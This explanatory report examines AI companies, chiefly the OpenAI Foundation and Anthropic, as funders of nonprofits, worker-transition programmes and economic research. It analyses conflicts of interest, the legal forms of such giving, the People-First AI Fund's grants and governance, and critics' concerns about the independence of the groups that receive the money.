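# AI companies as funders of civil society, worker transition programmes and economic research

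## Why these grants raise a question of independence

Several companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) now give money to people who study, represent or retrain the workers their products may displace. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit parent of ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI, runs a People-First AI Fund for community groups and a separate programme for workers and economic research. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, has an Economic Futures Research Fund and a fellowship scheme called Claude Corps, and it plans a Public Benefit Fund. Google's philanthropic arm, Google.org, pays for AI job training. AI companies also jointly fund a training academy that a teachers' union runs.

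Some leaders of these companies expect the harm themselves. In June 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay proposing better data on AI job losses, incentives to slow them and, if demand for labour fell for good, mechanisms such as a universal basic income, perhaps financed by taxes on "relevant companies". Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic was committing $200 million to research on policies it thought promising. Anthropic is therefore funding research on how to respond to displacement, and one possible response is a tax that it might have to pay.

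Bella DeVaan of the Institute for Policy Studies, a progressive research organisation, objected in Fortune (2026) that "the fox can't guard the henhouse." DeVaan doubts that any AI company will willingly set aside enough of its profits for everyone whom AI affects. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, answered that the company runs its research teams separately from its business teams and wants to be open when the research turns up bad news. Both remarks concern the funder. How the money affects recipients' judgement is a separate question, and the answer depends a good deal on how badly they need it.

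### Why the recipients need patrons

The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that a shared interest is not enough to make people form a group, because each person also needs a reason of their own to pay. Political scientists had assumed that people with a common grievance would form a group to press it more or less spontaneously.

Suppose one member of a group of *n* pays a cost *c* to produce benefits worth *v*, which all members share equally whether or not they paid. The group gains whenever *v* > *c*, but the member who paid gains only when *v*/*n* > *c*. If a million office workers could each give $20 to a campaign that turns every $20 into $200 of better severance terms, a worker who gave would get back a fiftieth of a cent from that payment. The same worker would share equally in the benefits of everyone else's payments without giving anything.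 If five companies lobbied against the same terms with the same tenfold return, each would get back $40 from its own $20, so it would pay.

According to the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, Olson's claim became known as the "zero contribution thesis". Olson allowed for exceptions in small groups and where there is coercion or selective incentives, meaning benefits that only members receive. Trade unions have used coercion in the form of compulsory dues. The main US association of retired people used selective incentives, growing from about 750,000 members in 1965 to 13 million in 1979 largely by selling medical insurance and tours and offering discounts.

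By the 1970s this theory did not easily explain why groups devoted to clean air, women's rights or the elderly were multiplying in Washington, since most of them could neither compel anyone to join nor offer much insurance. Jack Walker's *The Origins and Maintenance of Interest Groups in America* (1983) examined how these groups were funded. Walker took the names of national membership associations from a Washington directory, sent questionnaires to 913 of them in 1980 and 1981, and got 564 usable replies. He sorted the groups by who could join. "Profit-sector" groups were mostly trade associations, while "citizen groups" were open to anyone, whatever their occupation.

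The answer was patrons. Of the citizen groups, 89% had received outside money to get started, against 34% of the profit-sector groups. The difference persisted once they were running:

| Average share of 1980 revenue | Profit-sector groups | Citizen groups |
|---|---|---|
| Dues, publications and conferences | 89.2% | 47.4% |
| Gifts and grants from outside | 2.9% | 42.9% |
| of which individuals | 1.0% | 17.2% |
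| of which foundations | 0.2% | 12.8% |
| of which government | 1.2% | 8.9% |

The profit-sector column understates patronage somewhat because large firms often pay outsized "dues" to their trade associations, which Walker could not separate out. Groups also tended to stay with the kind of patron that had launched them. The rank correlation between start-up money and continuing money from the same source was 0.43 for foundations and 0.44 for individuals, where 0 means no association and 1 a perfect one.

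Patrons and groups also tended to agree. Among groups that received government money, 46% wanted more government intervention in society and 23% wanted less. Among groups without it, 21% wanted more and 62% wanted less. Walker read this as circumstantial evidence that agencies avoid sponsoring groups that don't share their sympathies. That seems the most likely explanation, but a single survey can't rule out that the money shifted the groups' views or that friendly groups were the ones that applied.

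Two of Walker's cases show how dependence on a funder can endanger an organisation. Students for a Democratic Society, a radical student movement, had more than 20,000 dues-paying members in 1966, but its main income was a series of grants from the United Auto Workers. When its politics moved too far from the union's, the union stopped the grants, and the movement's staff and central organisation collapsed almost at once. The National Student Association nearly collapsed in 1967 because its members learned that the Central Intelligence Agency had been funding it for years.

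Walker's survey left out trade unions, university research centres and groups that work in only one state or city, which include many of the bodies that AI companies now fund. Its figures therefore apply to these bodies only by analogy, though a neighbourhood job-training charity would probably find it no easier to live on dues than Friends of the Earth did. Walker did not think patronage was a bad thing, and argued that without it the United States would have far fewer groups and very few that speak for broad public interests. A displaced clerk is probably better off with a patron-funded advocate than with none, but the advocate's independence comes into question when the patron also sells the product that displaced the clerk.

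### What a conflict of interest is

The usual definition of a conflict of interest comes from Dennis Thompson, a political theorist who wrote about medicine. *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Biomedical Research* (Spevick, 2003) quotes it as "a set of conditions" in which professional judgement about a primary interest "tends to be unduly influenced" by a secondary one. The primary interest is the purpose the work is supposed to serve, such as a patient's welfare or the validity of research. The secondary interest is something else the person wants, such as income, and there is usually nothing wrong with wanting it. Rules concentrate on money mainly because it is easier to measure than ambition or friendship.

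The US Office of Research Integrity's *Conflicts of Interest (COI)* says that a conflict of interest lies in the situation and not in anyone's behaviour, and is not intrinsically a bad thing. A referee whose daughter plays for one of the teams has a conflict even if every call is correct. An economist who evaluates a retraining scheme with an AI company's money has one too. The primary interest is a correct estimate of whether the scheme works, and the secondary interest is the next grant. Saying so does not accuse the economist of wrongdoing. The conflict still matters because outsiders can't see how the economist weighed a doubtful result, and the economist may not be able to tell either.

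### Five ways money can shape work without a bribe

All the examples here are invented.

Influence can begin with the choice of whom to fund. Suppose an AI company receives applications from a charity that teaches laid-off clerks to use chatbots and another that campaigns for a legal limit on automated dismissals, and it funds the first. A year later, neither charity has changed its views, but the teaching charity has eleven staff and a seat at the state's hearings, while the campaigners have closed their office. Walker suspected that this pattern lay behind the figures on government money.

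Funders can also influence which questions get studied. A company might pay a university to find out which of three retraining courses gets people back to work fastest. The researchers might do a careful study, reach a true result and publish it in full, while nobody pays for a study of whether a slower rollout of the software would have saved the jobs. Spevick raised this worry about medicine, asking whether industry sponsors would begin to set research agendas. Funders of all kinds set agendas, and an agenda need not be self-serving. Anthropic's *A research agenda for the Economic Futures Research Fund* (2026), for example, invites work on how to tax AI-driven profits and welcomes ambitious proposals outside its five priorities.

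Control over data or publication gives a funder more direct influence. Often only the AI company knows what its customers do with its product. Suppose it shares its usage records with a research team, under a contract that lets its lawyers review any draft for confidential material. The team finds that customers in one industry cut their junior hiring by a third. The lawyers' review takes four months, and the legislature votes on a hiring bill before it ends, so legislators don't see the finding in time, even though nobody has altered the results.

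Self-censorship, which means holding back criticism for fear of losing money, needs no act by the funder at all. The director of a food bank is due to testify about AI and benefit cuts in February. The food bank's AI-company grant comes up for renewal in March. The director deletes a paragraph about the company, thinks of the six salaries that depend on the grant, and feels rather sensible about it. Because the evidence is a paragraph that nobody ever saw, this is the hardest of the five to document. It is also not inevitable. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026) notes the general risk of criticising grant makers, but also reports on PICO California, a faith-based organising network that belongs to a coalition critical of OpenAI. PICO accepted $450,000 from the OpenAI Foundation, said that the grant brought no advocacy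 restrictions beyond the usual ones for charities, and planned to stay in the coalition. (A group that already has a public record as a critic may find it easier to continue than a new one would to start.)

Finally, a funder can benefit from a recipient's good reputation. For example, a chief executive whom a senator asks about layoffs could respond by talking about the union-run training centre that the company supports. This answer would be more persuasive if the centre's teaching were excellent. Critics already regard AI companies' donations as an attempt to win goodwill from a worried public, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic expands AI support for nonprofits*. Anthropic replies that, as a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a stated public purpose), it balances its commercial interests against the public good.

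Thompson's definition fits the food bank director well, because the director's own judgement is at risk, but it fits the retraining study badly. Even if every researcher there were unbiased, the public could still learn a great deal about courses and nothing about the pace of rollout. Checking individual recipients for bias would miss that gap. To find it, someone would have to look at everything the funder paid for and identify what was absent. "Studies that measure what corporate money does" takes up the empirical question of whether corporate money measurably tilts results.

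### The legal forms the money takes

How much an outsider can check depends on the legal form of the gift. These are the US rules in outline:

| Form | What the giver must disclose | What the giver must pay out |
|---|---|---|
| Grant straight from a company | No public list of grants | Nothing beyond what it has contracted to pay |
| Corporate foundation, usually a private foundation | A yearly public tax return that lists each grant | About 5% of assets a year |
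| Nonprofit that controls the company, if it is a public charity | A yearly public tax return that lists larger grants | No minimum |
| Fund that the company owns, often a limited liability company (LLC) | No public list of grants | No minimum |
| In-kind support from a company (products, credits, staff or training) | No public list | No minimum |

A company that gives directly can announce a sum, spend it over any period and publish as much or as little as it likes. Anthropic's research fund is company money given this way. For such gifts, it helps to distinguish between what a company has pledged, what it has awarded to named recipients and what it has paid.

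A corporate foundation is a separate legal body and faces the strictest rules of the five. The payout rule often constrains it less than it seems to, because many corporate foundations hold few assets and pass on whatever the company gives them each year. The limit on ownership matters more. According to an Internal Revenue Service page that Longterm Wiki reproduces, a private foundation may generally hold no more than 20% of a business's voting stock, and the holdings of certain insiders count towards that limit.

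The OpenAI Foundation is not a foundation in this legal sense. It controls OpenAI's for-profit business and held about 26% of its shares after a restructuring in October 2025, and the two boards have nearly the same members. Ellen Aprill's *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?* explains why it still qualifies as a public charity. It had about $167 billion in assets at the end of 2025 and made about $41 million in grants that year, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). A 5% rule applied to those assets would require more than $8 billion a year. The comparison is a little unfair for 2025, because the nonprofit began the year with about $14 million on hand and most of its wealth is a stake in OpenAI, not cash. In March 2026 it pledged $1 billion over the following year (WTOP News, *OpenAI Foundation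 pledges $1B in grants*, 2026), which is still well under 1% of those assets.

Eldar and Orberg, who compare American, European and British law, see a general gap in the American rules, which strictly limit private foundations but let other nonprofits control businesses with few safeguards against the influence of outside investors. Public tax returns do not close this gap. OpenAI's figures for 2025 did not reach the press until December 2026, and Brian Mittendorf, a professor of accounting at Ohio State University, told WTOP News that such forms are poorly suited to showing how far OpenAI's activities serve its charitable mission. OpenAI's return for 2024, for example, listed early progress on Sora, its text-to-video model, among the year's accomplishments.

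A company-owned fund has no payout rule or separate charitable board unless the company creates them. Qazinform's *Anthropic pledges shares for public good* reported that Anthropic would wholly own its Public Benefit Fund, which would start with 5% of the company's shares if stockholders agree. Anthropic has said that none of this equity will go to lobbying or political donations, and has promised details of the fund's governance later. These are the company's own commitments, so their strength will depend on what it writes into the fund's governing documents.

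In-kind support is the hardest to value. A software company can count a free subscription at its list price, even though one more user may cost it very little, and US charities do not count donated staff time as contribution income on their tax returns. Free software also makes a charity reliant on the funder's product. A charity can spend a cash grant on anything the terms allow, but one that receives $20,000 of Claude or ChatGPT credits reorganises its casework around that product and has to decide whether to pay for it when the credits run out.

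## OpenAI's grants to community nonprofits

The People-First AI Fund awarded $100 million between December 2025 and October 2026 to small American nonprofits such as legal-aid offices, youth orchestras and local newsrooms. The fund grew out of a dispute over what OpenAI owed the public for turning a charity's work into a business, and several grantees had opposed OpenAI in it.

### How the fund arose

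OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory and added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to raise money. According to The Conversation's *OpenAI has deleted the word 'safely' from its mission* (2026), investors put in $6.6 billion in late 2024 on the condition that their money would become debt unless OpenAI became a more conventional business, with shares and no cap on profits. OpenAI's first restructuring plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based, became involved because they supervise charities on the public's behalf.

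EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of nonprofits, foundations and labour groups, formed to oppose the plan. Bloomberg Law's *Block OpenAI For-Profit Conversion, California Petitioners Urge* (2025) reported that the San Francisco Foundation and LatinoProsperity led a petition to California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on 9 April 2025. The signatories wanted Bonta to halt the conversion until he had determined the full market value of the nonprofit's assets and directed OpenAI to transfer that value to independent nonprofits. In the San Francisco Foundation's *Calling on California Attorney General to protect OpenAI charitable assets*, its chief executive, Fred Blackwell, put the assets at over $300 billion. Blackwell did not oppose conversions in general. He explained in KQED's *Calls Grow for OpenAI to Make Good on Its Promises* that the coalition wanted the assets properly counted and the process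 to end with an independent entity. California's health insurers had gone through a similar process in the 1990s.

Six days after the petition, OpenAI announced the members of a Nonprofit Commission to advise it on its philanthropy. They included Dolores Huerta, a labour organiser, and Robert Ross, who had run a foundation created by one of the insurer conversions. *OpenAI taps high-profile advisors for its nonprofit* (Goldman, 2025) suggested that the timing was related to strengthening OpenAI's credibility while it needed Bonta's approval. That seems likely to explain the timing partly, though OpenAI would have needed some plan for its philanthropy under any version of the restructuring.

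In May OpenAI gave up the idea of removing the nonprofit's control, but it did not concede the coalition's case. In a letter to Bonta that month, OpenAI (2025) wrote that many of the petition's legal arguments would "collapse under a fair account of the facts", and pointed out that Elon Musk was making some of them in a lawsuit against the company.

The Commission to Advise OpenAI's Nonprofit (2025) reported in July, after hearing from more than 500 people and 100 organisations. Its list of participants includes the San Francisco Foundation, LatinoProsperity and PICO California, all of them coalition members. Much of the report is lofty, but some of its recommendations are concrete:

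- an emergency fund, designed together with community partners, for local groups whose other funders were pulling out
- stronger conflict-of-interest rules and protection from interference by the for-profit business
- lasting support for advocacy, so that civil-society groups could "shape, contest, and co-govern" the use of AI
- an end to "appeasement", the Commission's word for grantees copying a funder's language and metrics to get money

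The Commission also wanted the nonprofit to stay in control of the company. Newsday noted that the Commission's recommendations were not binding on OpenAI. The Commission disbanded after it reported, and OpenAI's board thanked the members in a statement that made no specific commitments. But that same month, OpenAI pledged the $50 million that became the first People-First AI Fund.

The Commission's advice and the coalition's petition conflicted over whether the nonprofit should stay in charge of OpenAI. A separate charity given the assets, as the petition asked, could have funded OpenAI's critics without worrying about harm to its own subsidiary, but it would have had no say over how OpenAI builds AI. A nonprofit that stays in charge keeps that say, but it also has a large stake in the company's success.

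The attorneys general of California and Delaware focused on the nonprofit's control of the company. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the nonprofit appoints the company's directors and can remove them, and a safety committee of the nonprofit's board can stop the release of an AI model. OpenAI must give the Attorney General 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control or of the company's mission. Directors who sit on both boards must take yearly training on their duties to each, given by the company's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers. The memorandum does not require the nonprofit to give away any particular amount. Delaware secured similar terms, and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) adds that within a year the nonprofit had to have at least two directors who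 did not serve on the company's board.

The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, ended up with a stake then worth about $130 billion, less than half of Blackwell's figure. Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation told CalMatters that there were "a bazillion conflicts of interest here" (*OpenAI just cut a deal with California*, 2025).

### What the fund has given

| Round | Total | Recipients | Average grant | Selection |
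|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | $40.5 million | 208 | about $195,000 | Open call |
| First half of 2026 | $9.5 million | 6 | about $1.6 million | Board's recommendations |
| October 2026 | $50 million | 163 | about $307,000 | Open call |

Nearly 3,000 organisations applied for the first round, according to the OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund* (2026), and about 7% received grants. Outside advisers reviewed the applications and the board made the final decisions, as The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *OpenAI Awards $40.5 Million to a Wide Range of Nonprofits* (2025) reported. Few of the recipients had much to do with technology.

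The $9.5 million went to five health organisations and one journalism institute. The health organisations include Dollar For, which helps low-income patients get hospital bills forgiven, and Every Cure, which looks for new uses for approved drugs. The grants averaged about eight times the size of those in the first round.

The October 2026 recipients come from 35 states and Washington, D.C. The OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) lists examples including a New York group that wants to help renters understand their rent records and a Nashville jazz school that plans to make its concert archive searchable. Some of the money goes to networks such as the American Journalism Project, which invests in local newsrooms. If those grants are larger than the rest, a typical local group got less than the $307,000 average.

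How much a grant matters depends on the recipient's size. The fund generally requires recipients to have annual budgets between $500,000 and $10 million. An average first-round grant would equal 39% of a year's spending for a group at the bottom of that range and about 2% for one at the top. The Three Rivers Young People's Orchestras in Pittsburgh received $90,000, a tenth of its annual budget. That might pay for one or two members of staff, so losing it would harm an organisation of that size but not force it to close. PICO California received $450,000, more than twice the first-round average.

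All three rounds together equal 0.06% of the $167 billion in assets that the OpenAI Foundation reported for the end of 2025, like a household worth $500,000 giving away $300. Don Howard, head of the James Irvine Foundation, a large Californian grant maker, told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that the first round was "an embarrassingly small amount of money to commit to nonprofits". Most of the OpenAI Foundation's assets are OpenAI stock, not cash, so a comparison with its other giving is probably more informative. By early December 2026 it had approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars of that, according to IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026). The October round equals 5% of the amount approved. Most of the Foundation's money is meant for disease research, protection against AI risks, and a $250 million programme on jobs and the economy.

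### Who can apply, and who can't

Ordinary grants from the fund are unrestricted, so a recipient may spend the money on any part of its lawful work, including rent, wages and lobbying within the usual limits for charities. Applicants still have to describe what they would like to do with AI. The Pittsburgh orchestra proposed exploring an app that would match a conductor's remarks to recordings of the rehearsal, but it does not have to build one. The fund excluded regranting organisations in 2025 and admitted them in 2026. Their grants are restricted, and any money they pass on must fit the fund's priorities.

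Nor does the fund require anyone to use OpenAI's products. The OpenAI Foundation's *Committing to communities* (2026) promises that an applicant's choice of AI tools will not affect the decision. This largely avoids the dependence that free software credits can create. It is less neutral about AI in general, because a competitive applicant has to show "genuine interest" in learning about AI, experimenting with it or applying it. A tenants' union that wanted to keep automated screening out of local housing might qualify, but it would have to present its campaign as a way of engaging with AI. Even without a product rule, OpenAI stands to gain if thousands of nonprofits get used to working with chatbots. (The orchestra already used ChatGPT and mentioned this in its application.)

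The eligibility rules have a larger effect on research. Two days after the first call opened, OpenAI clarified in *A People-First AI Fund* (2025) that it would not consider programmes or centres inside larger institutions. Under the 2026 rules, this exclusion explicitly covers academic research centres, university-affiliated institutes and think tanks. The wording might still allow a free-standing think tank to apply, but such a think tank would struggle to show the deep community ties that OpenAI also looks for.

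The fund may exclude universities because they have fundraising departments and could easily crowd out food banks. But the exclusion also affects what the fund can find out. For example, a legal-aid office can get a grant to use a chatbot that tells people which benefits they can claim. A university team that wants to measure how often the chatbot wrongly tells people they don't qualify cannot get a grant, though the office could choose to hire the team with its own unrestricted money. Groups that contest AI face other obstacles, because the fund also excludes groups that spend less than $500,000 a year and projects that operate under another charity's legal status, which is a common way for new campaigns to start.

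The Commission had asked for money for groups that contest AI. Neither year's call lists that as a priority, although the 2025 call favoured projects in which residents help decide how their communities use AI. The three priorities were AI literacy, community innovation and economic opportunity in 2025, and support services, arts and journalism in 2026. Of the 2026 priorities, journalism leaves the most room for scrutiny of AI companies, because the money is unrestricted and a local newsroom can investigate a data centre or an automated welfare system.

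The board did not follow the open call's rule when it chose recipients itself. One of its six grants went to the Manton Center for Orphan Disease Research, part of Boston Children's Hospital. Other parts of OpenAI have also funded some research on AI's harms, through programmes where OpenAI sets the topic. In late 2025 the company offered $2 million for studies of AI and mental health, most of it meant for nonprofits, while it faced lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had driven people to suicide. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that critics called the programme "grantwashing", arguing that small grants could give researchers a conflict of interest and leave the largest risks unstudied.

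### Who governs the Foundation

In October 2026 the Foundation's board had eleven members, nine of whom also sat on the company's board: Bret Taylor, the chair; Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive; Adam D'Angelo; Sue Desmond-Hellmann; Paul Nakasone; Adebayo Ogunlesi; Nicole Seligman; and David Vélez and Robin Vince, two bankers who joined in July. The other two were Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee and attends the company's board meetings as an observer, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined in September, about six weeks before the attorneys general's deadline.

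The count of eleven comes from *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), by critics of the restructuring who had written to Bonta about it in May. They graded OpenAI as having met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control "but not the intent". That grade is their judgement, but the membership is easy to check and matches the directors Inside Philanthropy's *12 People to Know at the OpenAI Foundation* (2026) profiled in June, plus the three who joined later.

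This overlap matters for the grants because the board makes the final decisions on them. Nine of the eleven people who can approve or reject a community group's application are also responsible for a company the group might want to criticise. Some staff also have close ties to the company. Anna Makanju, who leads the Foundation's work on getting AI tools and training into nonprofits, previously ran global policy at OpenAI. Wojciech Zaremba, who leads its work on AI risks, co-founded OpenAI. The head of its disease programme, by contrast, came from an outside grant maker. As of late June, the Foundation had no executive director.

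*OpenAI Report Card* also points to OpenAI's $20 billion contract with the chip maker Cerebras, in which two directors, Altman and D'Angelo, hold personal stakes. Russell reports in *OpenAI skeptics ask Calif. AG Bonta to investigate execs' ties* that EyesOnOpenAI has asked Bonta to investigate the deal. The deal matters for how far one can rely on the same directors to notice and manage conflicts of interest, although it has little to do with grants to orchestras.

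The Foundation's wealth also rises and falls with the company. Of the $167 billion, about $140.2 billion was equity in OpenAI and $26.8 billion was rights to more of its shares, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). Denar.mk's *„OpenAI" очекува годинава да потроши 45 милијарди долари* reported that in December 2026 OpenAI was seeking new money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, after earlier aiming for $1.4 trillion. If the Foundation still holds about 26%, the difference is worth some $39 billion to it on paper, or 390 times everything the People-First AI Fund has awarded. Even a director with no personal greed could feel that protecting the share price was the most charitable thing to do.

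Selling shares would make the Foundation's funds less dependent on OpenAI's value, and EyesOnOpenAI has said it will press the Foundation to diversify in case AI valuations fall. OpenAI filed confidentially in June 2026 to sell shares to the public, which should make it easier for the Foundation to sell its own. But the Foundation has no minimum payout, so nothing requires it to sell.

### A corporate giving programme, or a charity that owns a company?

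Catherine Bracy runs TechEquity, a Californian nonprofit that belongs to the coalition. Bracy told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that the Foundation was "a glorified corporate social responsibility program, whether they're spending $50 million or $50 billion." Orson Aguilar of LatinoProsperity wondered whether it was a true foundation or "just a drawer on Sam Altman's desk". Size is beside the point in both remarks. Bracy put the reasoning behind them most directly in Vox's *OpenAI accidentally built one of the world's richest charities. Now what?* (2026), predicting that the two bodies are "never going to make a decision that is bad for the company." (Vox's publisher has a partnership agreement with OpenAI, which the article discloses.)

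Taylor has defended the same arrangement as a strength. When OpenAI announced the restructuring, he wrote that the more the company succeeds, the more the nonprofit's stake will be worth, and that the nonprofit will spend this value on philanthropy. The arithmetic is right, and the figures so far support it. The Foundation's predecessor made $7.5 million in grants in 2024, and the Foundation approved $1 billion in eight months of 2026.

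Taylor and Bracy agree that the Foundation does well when OpenAI does well. Taylor treats this as a source of money and Bracy treats it as a source of bias, and it can be both. The bias hardly matters for a grant to a jazz school, because nothing the school does could lower OpenAI's share price. It would matter a lot for a grant to a group campaigning for a law that would slow the sale of AI to employers. The Foundation will be able to afford that second grant, for the reason Taylor gives, but that is no reason to expect the board to make it.

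The critics' best evidence that a charity can control a company without sharing most of its directors is Denmark's Novo Nordisk Foundation. It also controls a very profitable company and depends on its success, but critics of OpenAI point out that it has a fully independent board and makes large, predictable grants each year. Bracy's "never" may be too strong, however, because the OpenAI Foundation has given money to several of its organised critics, which a purely defensive giving programme might have avoided. Those grants are small, though, and a company might also fund its critics in the hope of softening their criticism.

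### Whether the grants silence critics

According to Vox, several first-round recipients belong to the EyesOnOpenAI coalition. The best known is PICO California, which reported no special limits on its advocacy and planned to stay in the coalition. Its executive director, Joseph Tomás McKellar, said in January 2026 that PICO would keep urging the Foundation to expand its grant making. OpenAI could readily meet that demand, which is milder than the coalition's central one of putting the assets under independent control. But McKellar's short email did not withdraw the central demand, and it is weak evidence that PICO's position has softened.

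The coalition was still active in May 2026, five months after the first grants, when it wrote to Bonta again, citing evidence from the trial of Musk's lawsuit. It asked for an independent valuation of the nonprofit's assets and a review of whether the Foundation's governance guards against conflicts of interest. The press release from EyesOnOpenAI (2026) describes the coalition as having over 50 members in one place and more than 60 in another. Reports in 2025 gave similar numbers, so there is no obvious sign that many members had left. The release quotes Bracy, Aguilar and Teri Olle of Economic Security California. It does not quote McKellar, but this is unsurprising, since a press release can quote only a few members and these three are regular spokespeople for the coalition.

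PICO's case shows fairly clearly that the Foundation was willing to fund a known critic, that the grant did not require silence, and that at least one recipient felt free to say so in public. This rules out the crudest version of the worry, that the money is conditional on silence.

Such comments from grantees are weak evidence about self-censorship. A group that had held back would be unlikely to tell a reporter, so those that do speak up are a poor sample of the rest. McKellar was also speaking weeks after the award, whereas any pressure should be greatest when a grant comes up for renewal. The Foundation says that only a small number of the October 2026 recipients had been funded before. This could weaken the pressure, because a group that expects no second grant has little to lose, or strengthen it, if groups conclude that they have to stand out to be chosen again. PICO was also already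 on record as a critic. Most of the other 207 recipients had no position on OpenAI, and a grant might keep them from making a statement they would otherwise have made.

A better test would compare applicants that narrowly won a grant with those that narrowly missed one. With close to 3,000 applicants and 208 grants, many groups must have only just missed out. If the Foundation let researchers see the reviewers' scores, they could count how often groups just above and just below the cut-off signed letters, testified or published anything critical of AI companies over the next two years. A cruder test, which needs no help from OpenAI, would compare how often funded and unfunded coalition members signed the letters to Bonta before and after December 2025.

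During its lawsuit with Musk, OpenAI subpoenaed several nonprofits, including the San Francisco Foundation and other coalition members, for internal communications about their organising and funding, looking for links to Musk. Parties to a lawsuit often ask outsiders for documents, and it was reasonable for OpenAI's lawyers to ask whether Musk was paying for a campaign against the company. The nonprofits saw the demands as intimidation that insinuated ties to Musk and damaged their credibility. Ross, who had served on OpenAI's own Commission, called them "distressing".

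A coalition member that has grown quieter since 2025 might therefore have done so because of legal costs rather than its grant. The San Francisco Foundation, one of the country's largest community foundations, received a subpoena and remained an outspoken critic of OpenAI. In January 2026, Bell told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that OpenAI's charity and company were tied together "not just at the hips but at the ankles." A group with a budget of $600,000 would find it much harder to pay a lawyer and keep criticizing OpenAI.

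## OpenAI's money for workers and economic research

The OpenAI Foundation has pledged $250 million for work on AI and the economy. The company employs its own economists and gives smaller sums to outside researchers. The most serious accusation is that OpenAI has become reluctant to publish its economists' findings about harm to workers.

### The Foundation's $250 million

Jobs were one of the themes of the Foundation's $1 billion pledge in March 2026. Taylor, in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, mentioned early talks with unions, small business owners and economists. The details came on 27 May, when Siddarth and Zaremba, in *Economic Futures in the Age of AI*, committed "an initial $250M" over no stated period. (Anthropic's Economic Futures Research Fund is a separate programme, despite the similar name.)

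Part of the money is for measurement. Siddarth and Zaremba want to know who captures the value AI creates: workers through wages, firms through margins, customers through lower prices or governments through taxes. They argue that counting the tasks AI could automate is not enough, because much depends on how employers regroup the remaining tasks into jobs. They therefore want more countries to have something like the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, and an updated version of O*NET, the US government's database of what each occupation involves.

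Another part is for people whose work is disrupted soon. The options include support during a job search, easier access to unemployment insurance, and wage-loss insurance, which makes up some of the difference when a laid-off worker takes a lower-paid job. Siddarth and Zaremba concede that the evidence for traditional retraining is mixed. They want to judge programmes by whether people end up with better and more stable work, and are also interested in giving workers a say in how employers use AI.

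The rest is for a future in which much less of the economy's income reaches people as wages. Here the Foundation would study taxes on capital and windfall profits, public wealth funds like Norway's and Alaska's, and tax rates that adjust automatically if labour's share of income falls. A windfall tax would probably reduce OpenAI's profits and thus the value of the Foundation's assets, so the Foundation deserves credit for including it. But studying a tax costs much less than paying one, and a better test will come if a legislature takes up a proposal the Foundation funded.

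Zaremba leads this work as head of the Foundation's AI Resilience division. Taylor had presented jobs as a theme separate from AI Resilience, but the Foundation now groups the economy with biosecurity, cybersecurity and the division's other subjects. In August it was still looking for someone to lead an "Econ Lab", at a salary of $300,000 to $600,000.

NDTV's *OpenAI Foundation commits $250 million to help workers, economies navigate AI disruption* reports that the Foundation also plans to run some projects itself instead of acting only as an intermediary. The Foundation's job advertisement, *Head of Econ Lab*, suggests that this is because few economists yet do the research it wants, such as simulating economies populated by AI agents. The Foundation thinks that standard economics probably won't be enough if AI can do most paid work as well as people can. It also wants to hire a specialist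 in "gradual disempowerment", the idea that people could lose influence over the economy and government bit by bit as AI takes over their work. A funder that can't find anyone to fund has to hire people or seed a new organisation. The head of the lab will choose case by case between hiring, grants, fellowships and commissioned research.

That is a sensible reason, but it makes it harder for the programme to keep Siddarth and Zaremba's promise to invest in "independent" measurement and forecasting. A university team with a Foundation grant has another employer and a career that doesn't depend on OpenAI. The Econ Lab's staff would work for the Foundation itself, whose wealth is almost entirely OpenAI equity and most of whose directors also sit on the company's board.

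### What has come of it so far

The $250 million is a pledge, and named awards from it are hard to find. Siddarth and Zaremba expected to announce the first initiatives before the end of 2026. In October, La Nación's *La mayor donación de riqueza de la historia moderna* (2026) reported that neither the OpenAI Foundation nor Anthropic had published detailed plans for their very large philanthropic funds. In early November the OpenAI Foundation listed its ten latest announcements, and none was titled as an award from this programme. One was about help for city governments, which would fit the programme's aim of making public institutions more capable, so the foundation may be giving some of the money under another name.

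The $1 billion in grants that the Foundation had approved by early December might include some of this money. TMTPost's report on the Foundation's latest tax filing, *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构*, does not break the grants down by programme.

The company has been quicker, with much smaller sums. In OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026), it named 14 projects that will share $1 million in cash and up to $1 million in credits for its AI models. That averages about $71,000 in cash each, for six months' work. About half of the projects concern jobs, taxes or benefits:

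- The American Enterprise Institute and the Urban Institute are running a bipartisan commission that will link warning signs of job disruption to policy responses.
- The Progressive Policy Institute is designing "livelihood insurance", which would pay out when a whole occupation changes.
- The Tax Foundation is studying how governments could raise revenue if AI shifts income from wages to profits.

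Chalfant (2026) noted in *OpenAI funds new think tank projects* that the American recipients come from across the political spectrum, which makes it less likely that OpenAI chose them for their party politics. OpenAI still had influence through setting the topic, since its call asked applicants to test, challenge or build on ideas in a policy paper it had published in April. Some of the resulting projects fit OpenAI's commercial interests well. Two examine a "Right to AI", which could widen access to products that OpenAI sells, and another looks at how US states can generate more power as data centres multiply. Although OpenAI invited applicants to challenge its assumptions, none of the listed projects examines whether a slower rollout of AI would protect jobs.

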